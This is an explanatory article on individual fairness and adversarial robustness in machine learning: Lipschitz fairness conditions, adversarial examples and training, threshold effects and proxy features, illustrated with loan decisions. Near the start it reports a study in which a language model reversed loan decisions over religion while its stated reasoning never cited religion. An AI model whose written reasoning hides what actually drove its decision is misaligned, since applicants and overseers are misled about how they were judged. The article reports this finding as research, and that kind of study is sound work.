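# Adversarial robustness and individual fairness: when a small input change that alters a prediction is unequal treatment

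## What individual fairness and adversarial robustness mean

A machine-learning model is individually fair if it gives similar outputs to people who are similar for the task at hand. It is adversarially robust if its output stays the same under small changes to the input, including changes chosen deliberately to alter the prediction. Both requirements can apply to a model's decision on a single loan application. The fairness requirement grew out of work on discrimination in credit and advertising, while the robustness requirement grew out of work on image recognition and computer security.

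In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers and judge pairs of applications that differed in only one respect. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, refused one version and approved the other, although the finances were identical. Its written reasoning never cited religion. In the refusal it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and in the approval it treated the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness. Such reversals were not typical. Over 2,500 applications, the versions with a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often. Across loan decisions, hiring and university admissions, the study also found that English proficiency and the formality of the writing influenced some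 models' decisions without the models citing them.

The refused loan raises two different complaints. An engineer comparing the application before and after the edit would call the model fragile, because the answer changed when nothing relevant to repayment did. The engineer would object just as much if the edit had been a stray comma. The applicant would complain of unequal treatment, because another person with the same income and debts got the loan.

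### Individual fairness

The standard definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their starting case was online advertising. The Wall Street Journal had reported that a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 groups by such things as browsing history, location and shopping, and that a credit card company used the group to decide which card to show. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers. Deleting race or another sensitive attribute (a feature that should not influence the decision) from the data does not prevent this, because other fields often carry the same information. So Dwork and colleagues proposed to write down openly who counts as similar to whom, and to hold the classifier to it. This is the "awareness" of the title. Their condition is that for every two people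 x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The right-hand side, d(x, y), is the fair metric. It measures how different two people are with respect to the task, here as a number between 0 and 1. The distance is the same in both directions, and it is zero between a person and themselves. It can also be zero between people who are not identical, such as two loan applicants who differ only in religion, if religion has no bearing on repayment.

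M(x) is the model's output for person x, a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. Using probabilities lets the chance of approval fall gradually from the strongest applicant to the weakest. A certain yes and a certain no are the maximum distance apart, 1, so if the model could give only those answers, any two people less than 1 apart would need the same one. A chain of small steps from the strongest applicant to the weakest would then force one answer on everybody.

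D measures how far apart two such distributions are. The first choice of Dwork and colleagues is total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes a and halves the sum:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

Suppose the model approves x with probability 0.70 and y with probability 0.62. The refusal probabilities are then 0.30 and 0.38, and the total variation distance is ½ (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. The sum is halved because any probability removed from one outcome is added to another, so every shift is counted twice. With only two outcomes, the distance equals the gap between the two approval probabilities. A gap of 0.08 is allowed if the fair metric puts x and y 0.10 apart, but it violates the condition if the metric puts them 0.05 apart. If the metric puts them at distance zero, any gap is a violation.

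This rule is a Lipschitz condition, which means that the distance between two outputs may not exceed a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Here the constant is 1. The choice of D also matters. Under total variation distance, a 1% and a 2% chance of approval are only 0.01 apart, although one is double the other. Dwork and colleagues also consider a relative measure, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome, which puts them about 0.69 apart.

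A lender can satisfy the condition trivially by giving everybody the same distribution. The definition therefore also includes a loss function that represents what the lender wants, and the task is to find the mapping with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The metric still leaves the lender a good deal of freedom. For example, under the same metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser may target people with good credit and another may target people with poor credit, and both can comply.

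Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and did not want the lender to set it. They wanted it to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. Ideally it would capture who is truly similar to whom, but they conceded that in practice it would be society's best current approximation. They also said that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was one of the hardest parts of their framework. In response, they argued that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores or combinations of grades and test results.

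### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The robustness literature took its vocabulary from research on image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. They succeeded with every network they studied, and the changes were so slight that people could hardly see them. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to classify a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches. They used the name "adversarial examples" for inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, to change a model's prediction.

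Adversarial changes have to be chosen deliberately, because random changes seldom have the same effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Their adversarial changes were roughly a sixteenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a security paper first presented at a conference in 2013, had similarly shown that an attacker could modify malicious PDF files so that malware detectors let them through.

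Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation for why tiny input changes can have large effects. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 values and a change of one thousandth to each, the sum shifts by a hundred times the average weight, though no single pixel changes noticeably. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and their experiments supported this. Later networks have the same weakness, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent study of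 it.

Ideally a network would keep its answer under small changes to every valid input. Researchers usually settle for a property they can check one input at a time. As *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023) defines it, a network is locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input in a given neighbourhood of x. The usual neighbourhood is a ball, meaning all inputs within a distance ε of x, and the distance usually comes from a family called the ℓp norms. Two members of the family do most of the work:

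- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Square the change in each value, add the squares and take the root.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single value, however many other values have changed as well.

If a form has two fields, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and one changes by 0.06 and the other by 0.08, the ℓ2 distance is 0.10 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.08. A radius of 0.09 therefore allows this change under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2. The gap between the two distances can grow with the number of input values. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is 2.8.

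There is a good argument for using ℓ∞ with images. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that it is not rational for a classifier to respond when every pixel changes by less than that.

A small change is harder to define for the data in a form. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) ask whether changing a transaction from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and what the distance is between an Android phone and an iPhone. They also doubt that imperceptibility matters, since a fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector will not care how visible the change was. They replace distance with cost, so a change counts as within reach if the attacker can afford it. Changing the email address, weekday or hour of submission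 on a loan application costs almost nothing. Unlike the fair metric, cost need not be the same in both directions.

### Adversarial training

The most common way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which means training on the worst nearby version of each example instead of the example itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

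min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss (how wrong the model is), and S for the set of allowed changes, typically an ℓ∞ ball. E is the average over the data. In the inner maximisation, an attacker finds the allowed change δ that makes the loss largest. The trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss small even under that change, which is the outer minimisation.

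Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point in the ball, takes small steps in a direction that raises the loss, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. They restarted the search 100,000 times for each of a handful of images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. This is decent evidence that the search comes close to the worst case, though it does not rule out a rare, more damaging input that the search misses.

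The method worked well on simple pictures. On handwritten digits, one ordinary network correctly classified 99.2% of untouched images, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.8% of untouched images and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the test. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the corresponding figures for the adversarially trained network were 87.3% and 45.8%, which Mądry and colleagues called far from satisfactory.

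Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, applied the method to nearly 400,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. They let the attacker alter only what an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as stated income and debt ratio. A standard logistic regression identified 75.8% of the borrowers who later defaulted. It identified 65.0% when the attacker could change each rescaled field by at most 0.1, and 56.2% when the attack moved inputs toward the nearest decision boundary with no preset limit.

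Training on the limited attack raised the 65.0% to 86.8%, but the trained model caught only 71.0% of defaulters whose applications were unaltered. The attack appears, from the figures, to have altered only defaulters' applications, so the model may have partly learned to recognise traces of the attack. A change of 0.1 is also not obviously small on such a form. It means a tenth of the field's range, and before the researchers removed implausible values, stated incomes ran up to $8.7 million, against a median of $64,000.

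### Group fairness

Group fairness requires a statistic, such as the loan approval rate or the error rate, to be equal across demographic groups. Because it constrains averages, it does not determine which members of a group get loans.

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives an example with six applicants. Three belong to a protected group, and four have an attribute required for eligibility.

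| Applicant | Protected group | Essential attribute | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | approved |
| B | no | yes | approved |
| C | no | yes | refused |
| D | yes | no | refused |
| E | yes | yes | approved |
| F | yes | yes | approved |

Both groups have an approval rate of two in three, so group fairness holds. But C has the same essential attribute as B and gets the opposite decision, while A gets the loan without having that attribute.

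In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), language models rewrote real US consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles meant to sound like people of different ages, regions, education and social status. The models were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided what each complainant should get. The rates of monetary remedies differed between groups by no more than half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites altered the facts, and two independent AI auditors flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but the disagreement persisted among those that neither had flagged.

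## When the two conditions are mathematically the same and when they differ

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, replaced the sliding scale of the Lipschitz condition with two fixed numbers. Under their definition, a model f is ε-δ individually fair if, for every pair of possible people x and x′,

d(x, x′) ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

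The number ε fixes how close two people must be under the fair metric to count as similar, and δ is the largest gap allowed between the scores of similar people. For a classifier that outputs only a label, John and colleagues set δ to zero, so that similar people must get the same label. Local robustness at a given input x₀ looks much the same in this notation. For every input x,

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies label(x) = label(x₀),

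where the double bars stand for an ordinary ℓp distance.

The two conditions are the same if they use the same distance, cover the same inputs and compare the same outputs. Engineers wrote down nearly the same inequality before fairness researchers did. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked a prototype network for avoiding aircraft collisions. They called a network globally robust if any two inputs within δ of each other get confidence scores less than ε apart, for every label. This is ε-δ fairness with the letters swapped and an ordinary norm in place of the fair metric. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) call both properties input-output robustness.

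In practice, the two conditions usually differ in which inputs they cover, how they measure distance, and whether they compare scores or labels. Robustness research also tends to consider whether predictions are correct, which individual fairness does not.

### From a fair score to a stable decision

A score that meets a Lipschitz condition is also ε-δ fair. Suppose |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair of people. The lender picks a tolerable gap δ and sets ε = δ/L. Any two people within ε of each other then have scores at most L × δ/L = δ apart. If L = 2 and δ = 0.10, any two people within 0.05 of each other have scores at most 0.10 apart.

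ε-δ fairness does not imply the Lipschitz condition. For a fixed ε and δ, the score can jump by up to δ between two people who are almost identical, whereas under any Lipschitz constant the difference in scores must shrink to zero as the distance does. For fairness, this matters most at distance zero. If the fair metric puts two applicants who differ only in religion at distance zero, the Lipschitz condition requires equal scores, but ε-δ fairness with δ = 0.05 permits a model to consistently score applicants of one religion up to 0.05 lower.

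Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, proved that the Lipschitz condition with constant L is equivalent to stability at every scale, meaning that for every positive ρ, a perturbation that moves each input by at most ρ changes the output by at most Lρ. The calculation above shows that the Lipschitz condition implies stability. For the converse, take two people at distance ρ > 0 and consider the perturbation that turns the first into the second and leaves everyone else unchanged. It moves nobody by more than ρ, so the two scores differ by at most Lρ, which is the Lipschitz condition for that pair. If the two people are at distance zero, the same argument applies at every scale, so their scores differ by at most Lρ for every positive ρ and must be equal. An individually fair score is therefore the same as a score that is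 robust at every scale, provided that the fair metric also measures the perturbations.

Loan applicants, however, mostly care about the decision. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold t, and take an applicant x whose score is above t + δ. Anyone within ε of x has a score of at least f(x) − δ, which is above t, so the lender approves them too. By the same reasoning, if x scores below t − δ, the lender rejects everyone within ε of x. An ε-δ fair score therefore gives a stable decision, within distance ε, for everyone whose score is more than δ from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60 and δ = 0.05, an applicant who scores 0.66 gets the same decision as all similar applicants, because none of them scores below 0.61. This isn't guaranteed for an applicant who scores 0.63, since a similar applicant may score 0.58 and be rejected.

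If the score f has Lipschitz constant L, a decision made by comparing f(x) with a threshold t cannot change within any distance smaller than |f(x) − t|/L, so the safe distance grows with the margin. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built image classifiers on this calculation in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Their network calculates how much any other class could gain on the top-scoring class if an attacker moved the input by ε in the worst direction, and it returns an answer only if the top class would still score highest. The safe distance therefore varies from one input to the next, whereas Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) point out in *Individual Fairness Revisited* that a fairness guarantee imposes the same constraint at every point.

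The results above measure distance under the fair metric. Robustness in the ordinary sense also depends on how the two distances compare. If an ordinary change of size r never moves a person by more than c × r under the fair metric, then a decision that is stable within a fair distance of ε is also stable within an ordinary distance of ε/c.

A stable decision does not make the score fair. Suppose two similar applicants score 0.65 and 0.95 and the threshold is 0.60. Both get the loan, and small changes to either application may not alter the decision. Yet the scores are 0.30 apart, and if the lender also uses them to set interest rates, the two applicants will pay different rates. Stability can also fail to ensure fairness because checking it around some inputs proves nothing about others, and because two people can be similar under the fair metric but far apart under an ordinary distance.

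### All pairs of people, or the surroundings of given inputs

A local robustness check starts from one given input, whereas individual fairness compares two inputs and fixes neither. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) stress that both people are unknown and can lie anywhere in the input space, so approximations that work near one fixed input no longer apply. *Fairify* (2022), a method for verifying fairness in neural networks, also starts from the observation that local robustness tools cannot verify individual fairness.

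The difference between the two conditions disappears if local robustness holds at every possible input. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) calls this global robustness, which is strictly stronger than local robustness at any finite list of inputs.

Fairness researchers also differ on what "every pair" covers. Dwork and colleagues wrote their condition for the set of real individuals, which they explicitly distinguished from the potentially huge set of all possible encodings of individuals. John and colleagues and Benussi and colleagues require the condition for all valid inputs, whether or not anyone like that exists. Gupta and colleagues define a runtime version that applies only to the inputs a deployed model has received so far. They prove that a model that is robust over all inputs passes the runtime check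 on every sequence of decisions, but that passing the check does not guarantee robustness over all inputs.

Gupta and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a bad pair that never occurs does no harm. That is reasonable for road signs but less convincing for discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from one group, and no one with a similar income applies from another group. The runtime check finds no violation, although the refused applicants would have got the loan if they had belonged to the other group.

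Considering only a finite set of people also weakens the Lipschitz condition. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) points out that every model has some effective Lipschitz constant on a finite dataset. This constant is the largest ratio of output gap to input distance over all pairs. (No such constant exists if two people at distance zero get different outputs.) Reporting that a model is Lipschitz on a dataset is therefore uninformative unless the report also states the size of the constant and which pairs were used to compute it.

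### The fair metric and ordinary distance

Unlike an ℓp distance, the fair metric can be zero between two different inputs, so fairness researchers can treat a large change to an input as no change at all. John and colleagues do this by setting a separate threshold for each feature. A loan applicant's income might be allowed to vary a little, the amount of the loan not at all, and religion without limit. If every feature gets the same threshold, the scheme reduces to the ℓ∞ distance. If the sensitive attributes can vary freely and nothing else can, it reduces to the simplest form of individual fairness, in which two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute must get the same decision.

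Robustness can also be a special case of fairness. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes global robustness as global fairness with an empty list of sensitive attributes.

A classifier that meets the definition of global fairness in Athavale and colleagues' 2024 paper is also robust to small changes in the non-sensitive features, as long as every combination of features is a possible input. The definition requires the same label for any two people who differ in the sensitive attribute and whose other features are within ε of each other. This indirectly constrains pairs from the same group too. Suppose x and x′ are two men whose other features are within ε, and y is a woman whose other features are exactly those of x. The condition applies to x and y, and to y and x′, so all three must get the same label.

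Two small models show what happens when the distances disagree. Both approve an applicant whose score is at least 0.6.

Model A computes its score as

0.5 + 0.02a + 0.2s,

where a is the applicant's income on a scale from −1 to 1, and s is the applicant's group, either 0 or 1. Scores in group 0 run from 0.48 to 0.52, and model A refuses everyone. Scores in group 1 run from 0.68 to 0.72, and it approves everyone. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can move income by 0.1, which shifts the score by 0.002. It cannot turn a 0 into a 1. Even an attacker who managed to enter a group of 0.1 or 0.9 would shift the score by at most 0.022 in total, while nobody's score is closer than 0.08 to the threshold. So no change of this size flips any decision, for any possible applicant. Model A is globally robust at this radius and decides entirely by group.

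Under a fair metric that ignores group, two applicants with the same income are at distance zero. Model A scores them 0.2 apart, so it violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant.

Yeom and Fredrikson offer another way to expose model A, by working backwards from the model to the metric that would excuse it. For a linear score they prove that, among weighted ℓp distances, the tightest metric under which the score is fair multiplies the difference in each feature by the size of its coefficient and adds up the results. For model A this gives

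0.02|a − a′| + 0.2|s − s′|.

Under this metric, two applicants with the same income but different groups are 0.2 apart, while the richest and poorest applicants within one group are only 0.04 apart. To defend model A as individually fair, a lender would have to argue that the first pair is less similar than the second.

Model B has no group feature. It computes its score as

0.5 + 2a,

with income a between −0.25 and 0.25, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Let the fair metric be d = 2|a − a′|. The gap between two scores is then exactly equal to the distance between the applicants, and the score is individually fair. But moving a from 0 to 0.1 raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7 and turns a refusal into an approval. At a = 0, then, the decision is not robust to an ℓ∞ change of 0.1. This agrees with the margin rule. The applicant's score is 0.1 below the threshold, and under this metric L is 1,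 so the decision is safe only against fair distances below 0.1, or income changes below 0.05.

Whether model B has a defect depends on the choice of metric, which should reflect what the income change represents. If the change is a real difference in income that matters for repayment, there is nothing wrong with a higher score. If it is the size of an ordinary error in reported incomes, two applicants with the same true income may fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and a metric that puts them 0.2 apart is hard to justify.

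*fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for testing individual fairness and compares the two criteria in an appendix. In the paper's formulation, each criterion combines a bound ε on the distance between inputs with a bound δ on the distance between outputs, and the paper describes the two as "nearly identical". The robustness criterion applies near one point x, while the fairness criterion applies to pairs in general and also requires ε ≥ δ. This requirement fits the original Lipschitz condition, but it means little unless the two distances share a scale.

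Castiglione and colleagues nevertheless conclude that robustness tests look for vulnerability to anomalous or adversarial inputs, while fairness tests look for sensitivity to protected attributes. They also warn that, with some similarity metrics, a fairness test can respond to every variation in the input and flag a model's use of legitimate information. Models A and B support both points. A test that measures only how steeply a score can change would rate model B about ten times worse, since its slope is 2 and model A's steepest slope is about 0.2, even though model A is the one that discriminates.

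### Hard labels and the threshold problem

The lender's yes-or-no decision is unfair even though model B's score is fair under its fair metric. Applicants with a = 0.04 and a = 0.06 score 0.58 and 0.62. That metric puts them 0.04 apart, but one gets a yes and the other a no, so their outcomes are 1 apart.

Moving the cut-off does not help, because any cut-off that approves some applicants and refuses others separates two neighbours in the ranking. Suppose 21 applicants have scores from 0.30 to 0.70 in steps of 0.02, and the scores measure creditworthiness perfectly, so that neighbours are 0.02 apart under the fair metric. A cut-off of 0.60 refuses the applicant at 0.58 and approves the one at 0.60, while a cut-off of 0.50 separates the applicants at 0.48 and 0.50. Because the list is finite, the cut-off has an effective Lipschitz constant, but it is 1/0.02 = 50, and the fairness condition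 requires 1.

Now let the lender run a lottery in which each applicant's chance of approval equals their score. Neighbours' chances differ by 2 percentage points, exactly as much as the metric allows. The strongest applicant still has a 70% chance and the weakest a 30% chance, and the average number of approvals is 10.5, against 11 with a cut-off of 0.50. (Whether a lottery is a fair way to hand out loans is a separate dispute.)

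How the lender draws the lots also matters. If the lender draws independently for the applicants at 0.50 and 0.52, they get different outcomes half the time. This still satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition, which compares only the applicants' chances.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, use a stricter test that measures how often the outcomes themselves differ. They examine a known method of turning a randomised classifier into a fixed one, which in effect assigns each input its own pseudo-random threshold. They prove that this method can treat every pair in a dataset almost as inconsistently as coin tosses would, even if the original probabilities were perfectly fair.

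Their alternative is for the lender to draw one random threshold r between 0 and 1 and apply it to everybody. Two neighbours then get different outcomes only if r falls between their scores, which happens 2% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that this exactly preserves the fairness of the original score in expectation.

Drawing a single threshold r for everyone makes the total number of approvals erratic. With the 21 applicants, there is a 30% chance that r falls below every score and the lender approves everyone, and a 30% chance that r falls above every score and the lender approves nobody. Independent draws would usually produce between 8 and 13 approvals. If r falls within the range of scores, it is an ordinary cut-off that separates two neighbours, so the lender treats those two similarly only in their chances of approval before the draw.

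Wu and colleagues acknowledge that randomised decisions also have drawbacks. The same person may get different answers at different times, and an attacker can keep trying. If an applicant with a 30% chance of approval can apply five times, with a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one approval is 83%.

The impossibility holds beyond the 21 applicants. Suppose a classifier gives hard labels and is fair in the strict sense, so that any two people within some positive distance ε get the same label. Suppose also that a continuous path of possible applicants joins two people, for example by raising income a little at a time. If small changes in the features mean small distances under the fair metric, we can divide the path into finitely many steps shorter than ε. The label stays the same across each step, so it is the same at both ends. The classifier must therefore be constant on every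 connected region, meaning any region in which such a path links every two points. The Lipschitz condition gives the same result because it forces people closer than 1/L to share a label.

Leino and colleagues similarly note that unless a model is entirely degenerate, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, and local robustness fails at those inputs.

Randomising over a short list of classifiers does not fully solve the problem. Wu and colleagues prove that some unfairness remains if the possible inputs form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and at least one classifier on the list gives more than one label. With k equally likely classifiers, some people who are arbitrarily close together will have outcomes that differ with probability at least 1/k. With 100 equally likely cut-offs, that minimum is 1%.

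The words "connected region" matter in Model A because its possible inputs form two separate segments, one for each group, at an ℓ∞ distance of 1. The decision is constant on each segment, so it can be globally robust and still differ between the groups. A fair metric that ignores group puts each point of one segment at distance zero from the matching point of the other. This connects the segments, so the only fair hard decisions are to approve everybody or refuse everybody.

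Athavale and colleagues describe two earlier verification methods that divide the input space into separate regions by categorical features, such as type of employment, and compare only pairs in the same category. Labels may then change between categories but not within one, so a continuous feature such as income can never change a decision by itself, which is a severe restriction on a lender.

Another solution is to compare scores, which can change gradually across a boundary. Katz and colleagues preferred their score-based definition partly for this reason. It requires two neighbouring inputs near a boundary to get similar confidence levels but allows their labels to differ.

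Athavale and colleagues still compare labels but also consider the model's confidence. In their 2024 definition, if the model is sufficiently confident about one input, every input close to it must get the same label. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) found this too restrictive and, in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, introduced a symmetric version in which the labels must agree only if the model is confident about both inputs. For example, if the confidence threshold is 0.7 and a model approves one applicant with confidence 0.72 but refuses a close neighbour with confidence 0.55, the pair violates the 2024 definition but not the 2026 one. The argument for the weaker rule is that somebody may review the low-confidence cases by hand. If the lender acts on them automatically, the refused applicant can still object that a very similar applicant was approved.

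Leino and colleagues give their classifier an extra output, abstention, for inputs too close to a boundary. Their definition of global robustness treats an abstention as compatible with any label. For the 21 applicants, a lender could refuse everyone up to 0.54, approve everyone from 0.66, and send the five in between to a loan officer. No refused applicant is then within 0.10 of an approved one. But the applicant at 0.54 is refused while the one at 0.56 gets a human review. If that review counts as a separate outcome, as it surely does for a loan applicant, similar applicants are still treated differently at the edges of the middle band.

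### Another person's output, or the correct answer

Local robustness, like individual fairness, compares a model's output on one input with its outputs on nearby inputs. But most work on local robustness also refers to the correct label. Katz and colleagues call a changed input adversarial only if the network classified the original correctly. Adversarial training uses the correct label in its loss, and the usual measure of success is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

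Individual fairness doesn't depend on whether predictions are correct, so *Fairify* verifies it without true labels. If a model refuses two similar applicants who would both have repaid, it passes a fairness check because it treated them alike, but both refusals count as errors in a test of accuracy under attack. A model that refuses everyone is individually fair and locally robust at every input, but if 80% of applicants would have repaid, it is wrong about 80% of them even without an attack.

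Benussi and colleagues keep the two aims apart in the loss function they use for training:

λ × L(f(x), y) + (1 − λ) × |f(x) − f(x*)|.

Here L is the ordinary loss, y is the true label, and x* is the person similar to x whose score differs most from that of x. Only the first term uses the true label. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. At λ = 1 the model is trained only for accuracy, and at λ = 0 it could minimize the loss by giving everyone the same score.

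The distinction matters most when similar people have different true labels. For example, one of two nearly identical borrowers may lose a job and default on a loan. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is locally robust with radius ε at two inputs and gives them different labels, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. So no classifier can be robustly correct about two such borrowers if they are 2ε apart or less. An individually fair score can still give both of them 0.5.

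## How the choice of similarity metric decides the outcome

A model whose decision stays the same under every change of size r, measured in an ordinary norm, is also fair if any two people who are similar under the fair metric lie within r of each other. Many fair metrics don't meet this condition. If the fields on a loan form all run from 0 to 1 and the metric ignores group, a robustness guarantee needs an ℓ∞ radius of 1 to cover two applicants who differ only in group. A ball of that radius contains every possible application, so only a model that gives everyone the same answer could pass. The guarantee therefore needs to cover a region whose shape depends on the fair metric, rather than a larger ball.

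### Weighted, Mahalanobis and embedding metrics

The simplest family is the weighted ℓp metric,

d(x, x′) = (Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

in which each feature i has its own weight wᵢ, zero or more. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary ℓp distance. Benussi and colleagues give sensitive features a weight of zero and suggest tuning the other weights according to how strongly each feature correlates with the sensitive ones.

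If a feature has a weight of zero, the metric ignores any change in it. Suppose p = 2 and the weights on income, debt and group are 1, 1 and 0. The points within 0.1 of an applicant then form a cylinder with a radius of 0.1 in income and debt that extends along the whole range of the group feature. A robustness check over this cylinder compares the applicant with financially similar people in both groups. Model A, which decides entirely by group, passed the ordinary robustness check but would fail this one.

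The Mahalanobis metric can also discount combinations of features:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′)).

S is a square matrix with one row and one column per feature, chosen so that the expression under the root is never negative. Its diagonal entries weight individual features, and its off-diagonal entries determine how differences in pairs of features combine. If the off-diagonal entries are all zero, this is a weighted ℓ2 metric.

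A third option is to measure distance on a learned embedding. A function φ, usually a neural network, turns each person's record into a list of numbers, and the metric is a weighted or Mahalanobis distance between two people's lists. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that a Mahalanobis metric is already a simple case of this, because it equals the straight-line distance after a linear transformation of the features.

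Benussi and colleagues note that embeddings are more flexible but harder to interpret. That is a serious drawback if the metric is supposed to be public and open to dispute, as Dwork and colleagues wanted. A regulator who can argue about a weight of 0.3 on debt would struggle to do the same with thousands of network parameters.

### Proxies

A metric that gives group membership zero weight can still separate applicants by group through postcode. In a segregated city, two applicants from different groups may have the same finances but live in different districts. If postcode has a positive weight, the metric puts them some distance apart and permits a model to treat them differently to that extent. Lenders have long done this deliberately through redlining, which means denying or limiting services to particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour.

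The substitution can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study of Facebook that found a threshold for predicting whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Deleting that field from his own profile would not have hidden his preference.

The lender could give postcode a weight of zero as well, but that also discards whatever postcode legitimately indicates about repayment. A Mahalanobis metric allows a narrower exemption. Suppose a form has one index for the applicant's district and another for shopping habits, and members of group 1 score on average 0.4 higher on the district index and 0.3 higher on the shopping index. Consider the metric

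d² = (income gap)² + (0.6 × district gap − 0.8 × shopping gap)².

Two applicants with equal incomes who differ by the typical group gap, 0.4 on district and 0.3 on shopping, are at distance zero, because 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. If one applicant is instead 0.4 higher on district and 0.3 lower on shopping, their distance is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A weighted metric can put the first pair at distance zero only by ignoring both indices, which would put the second pair at distance zero too. Researchers use the term "sensitive subspace" for the set of directions that such a metric ignores.

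The exemption is still crude. It applies equally to two members of the same group who differ by 0.4 and 0.3, even if the difference matters for repayment in their case. It also relies on correlations, which don't show why the groups differ.

Benussi and colleagues found some evidence that dropping sensitive features is not enough to ensure individual fairness. They trained networks without those features and calculated how far apart the outputs for similar people could be. Pairs at a distance of 0.25 could have outputs more than 0.5 apart, enough to put them on opposite sides of the usual threshold. The researchers attribute these gaps to hidden dependencies between the remaining features and the sensitive ones. That is plausible, but the calculation doesn't show that proxies are the cause, since a network whose output changes steeply with income would also produce large gaps.

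### Working backwards from the model

The Yeom and Fredrikson method that exposed model A searches for the smallest metric under which a finished model is individually fair. It is based on the idea that people may find it easier to judge a given metric than to construct one.

The metric's distances have to be small, because large enough distances make any model count as fair. If everybody is at distance 1 from everybody else, any model whose scores lie between 0 and 1 is individually fair. Yeom and Fredrikson call a metric minimal within a family of metrics if the model is fair under it and every other metric in the family under which the model is fair has a larger distance for at least one pair of people.

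Their Theorem 1 covers the family of all metrics. For any model h, there is exactly one minimal metric:

d(x, x′) = D(h(x), h(x′)),

where D is the distance between outputs. Two people are exactly as different as the model's outputs for them. The proof is short. The model is fair under this metric, with equality for every pair, and any metric that put some pair closer together would violate the fairness condition for that pair.

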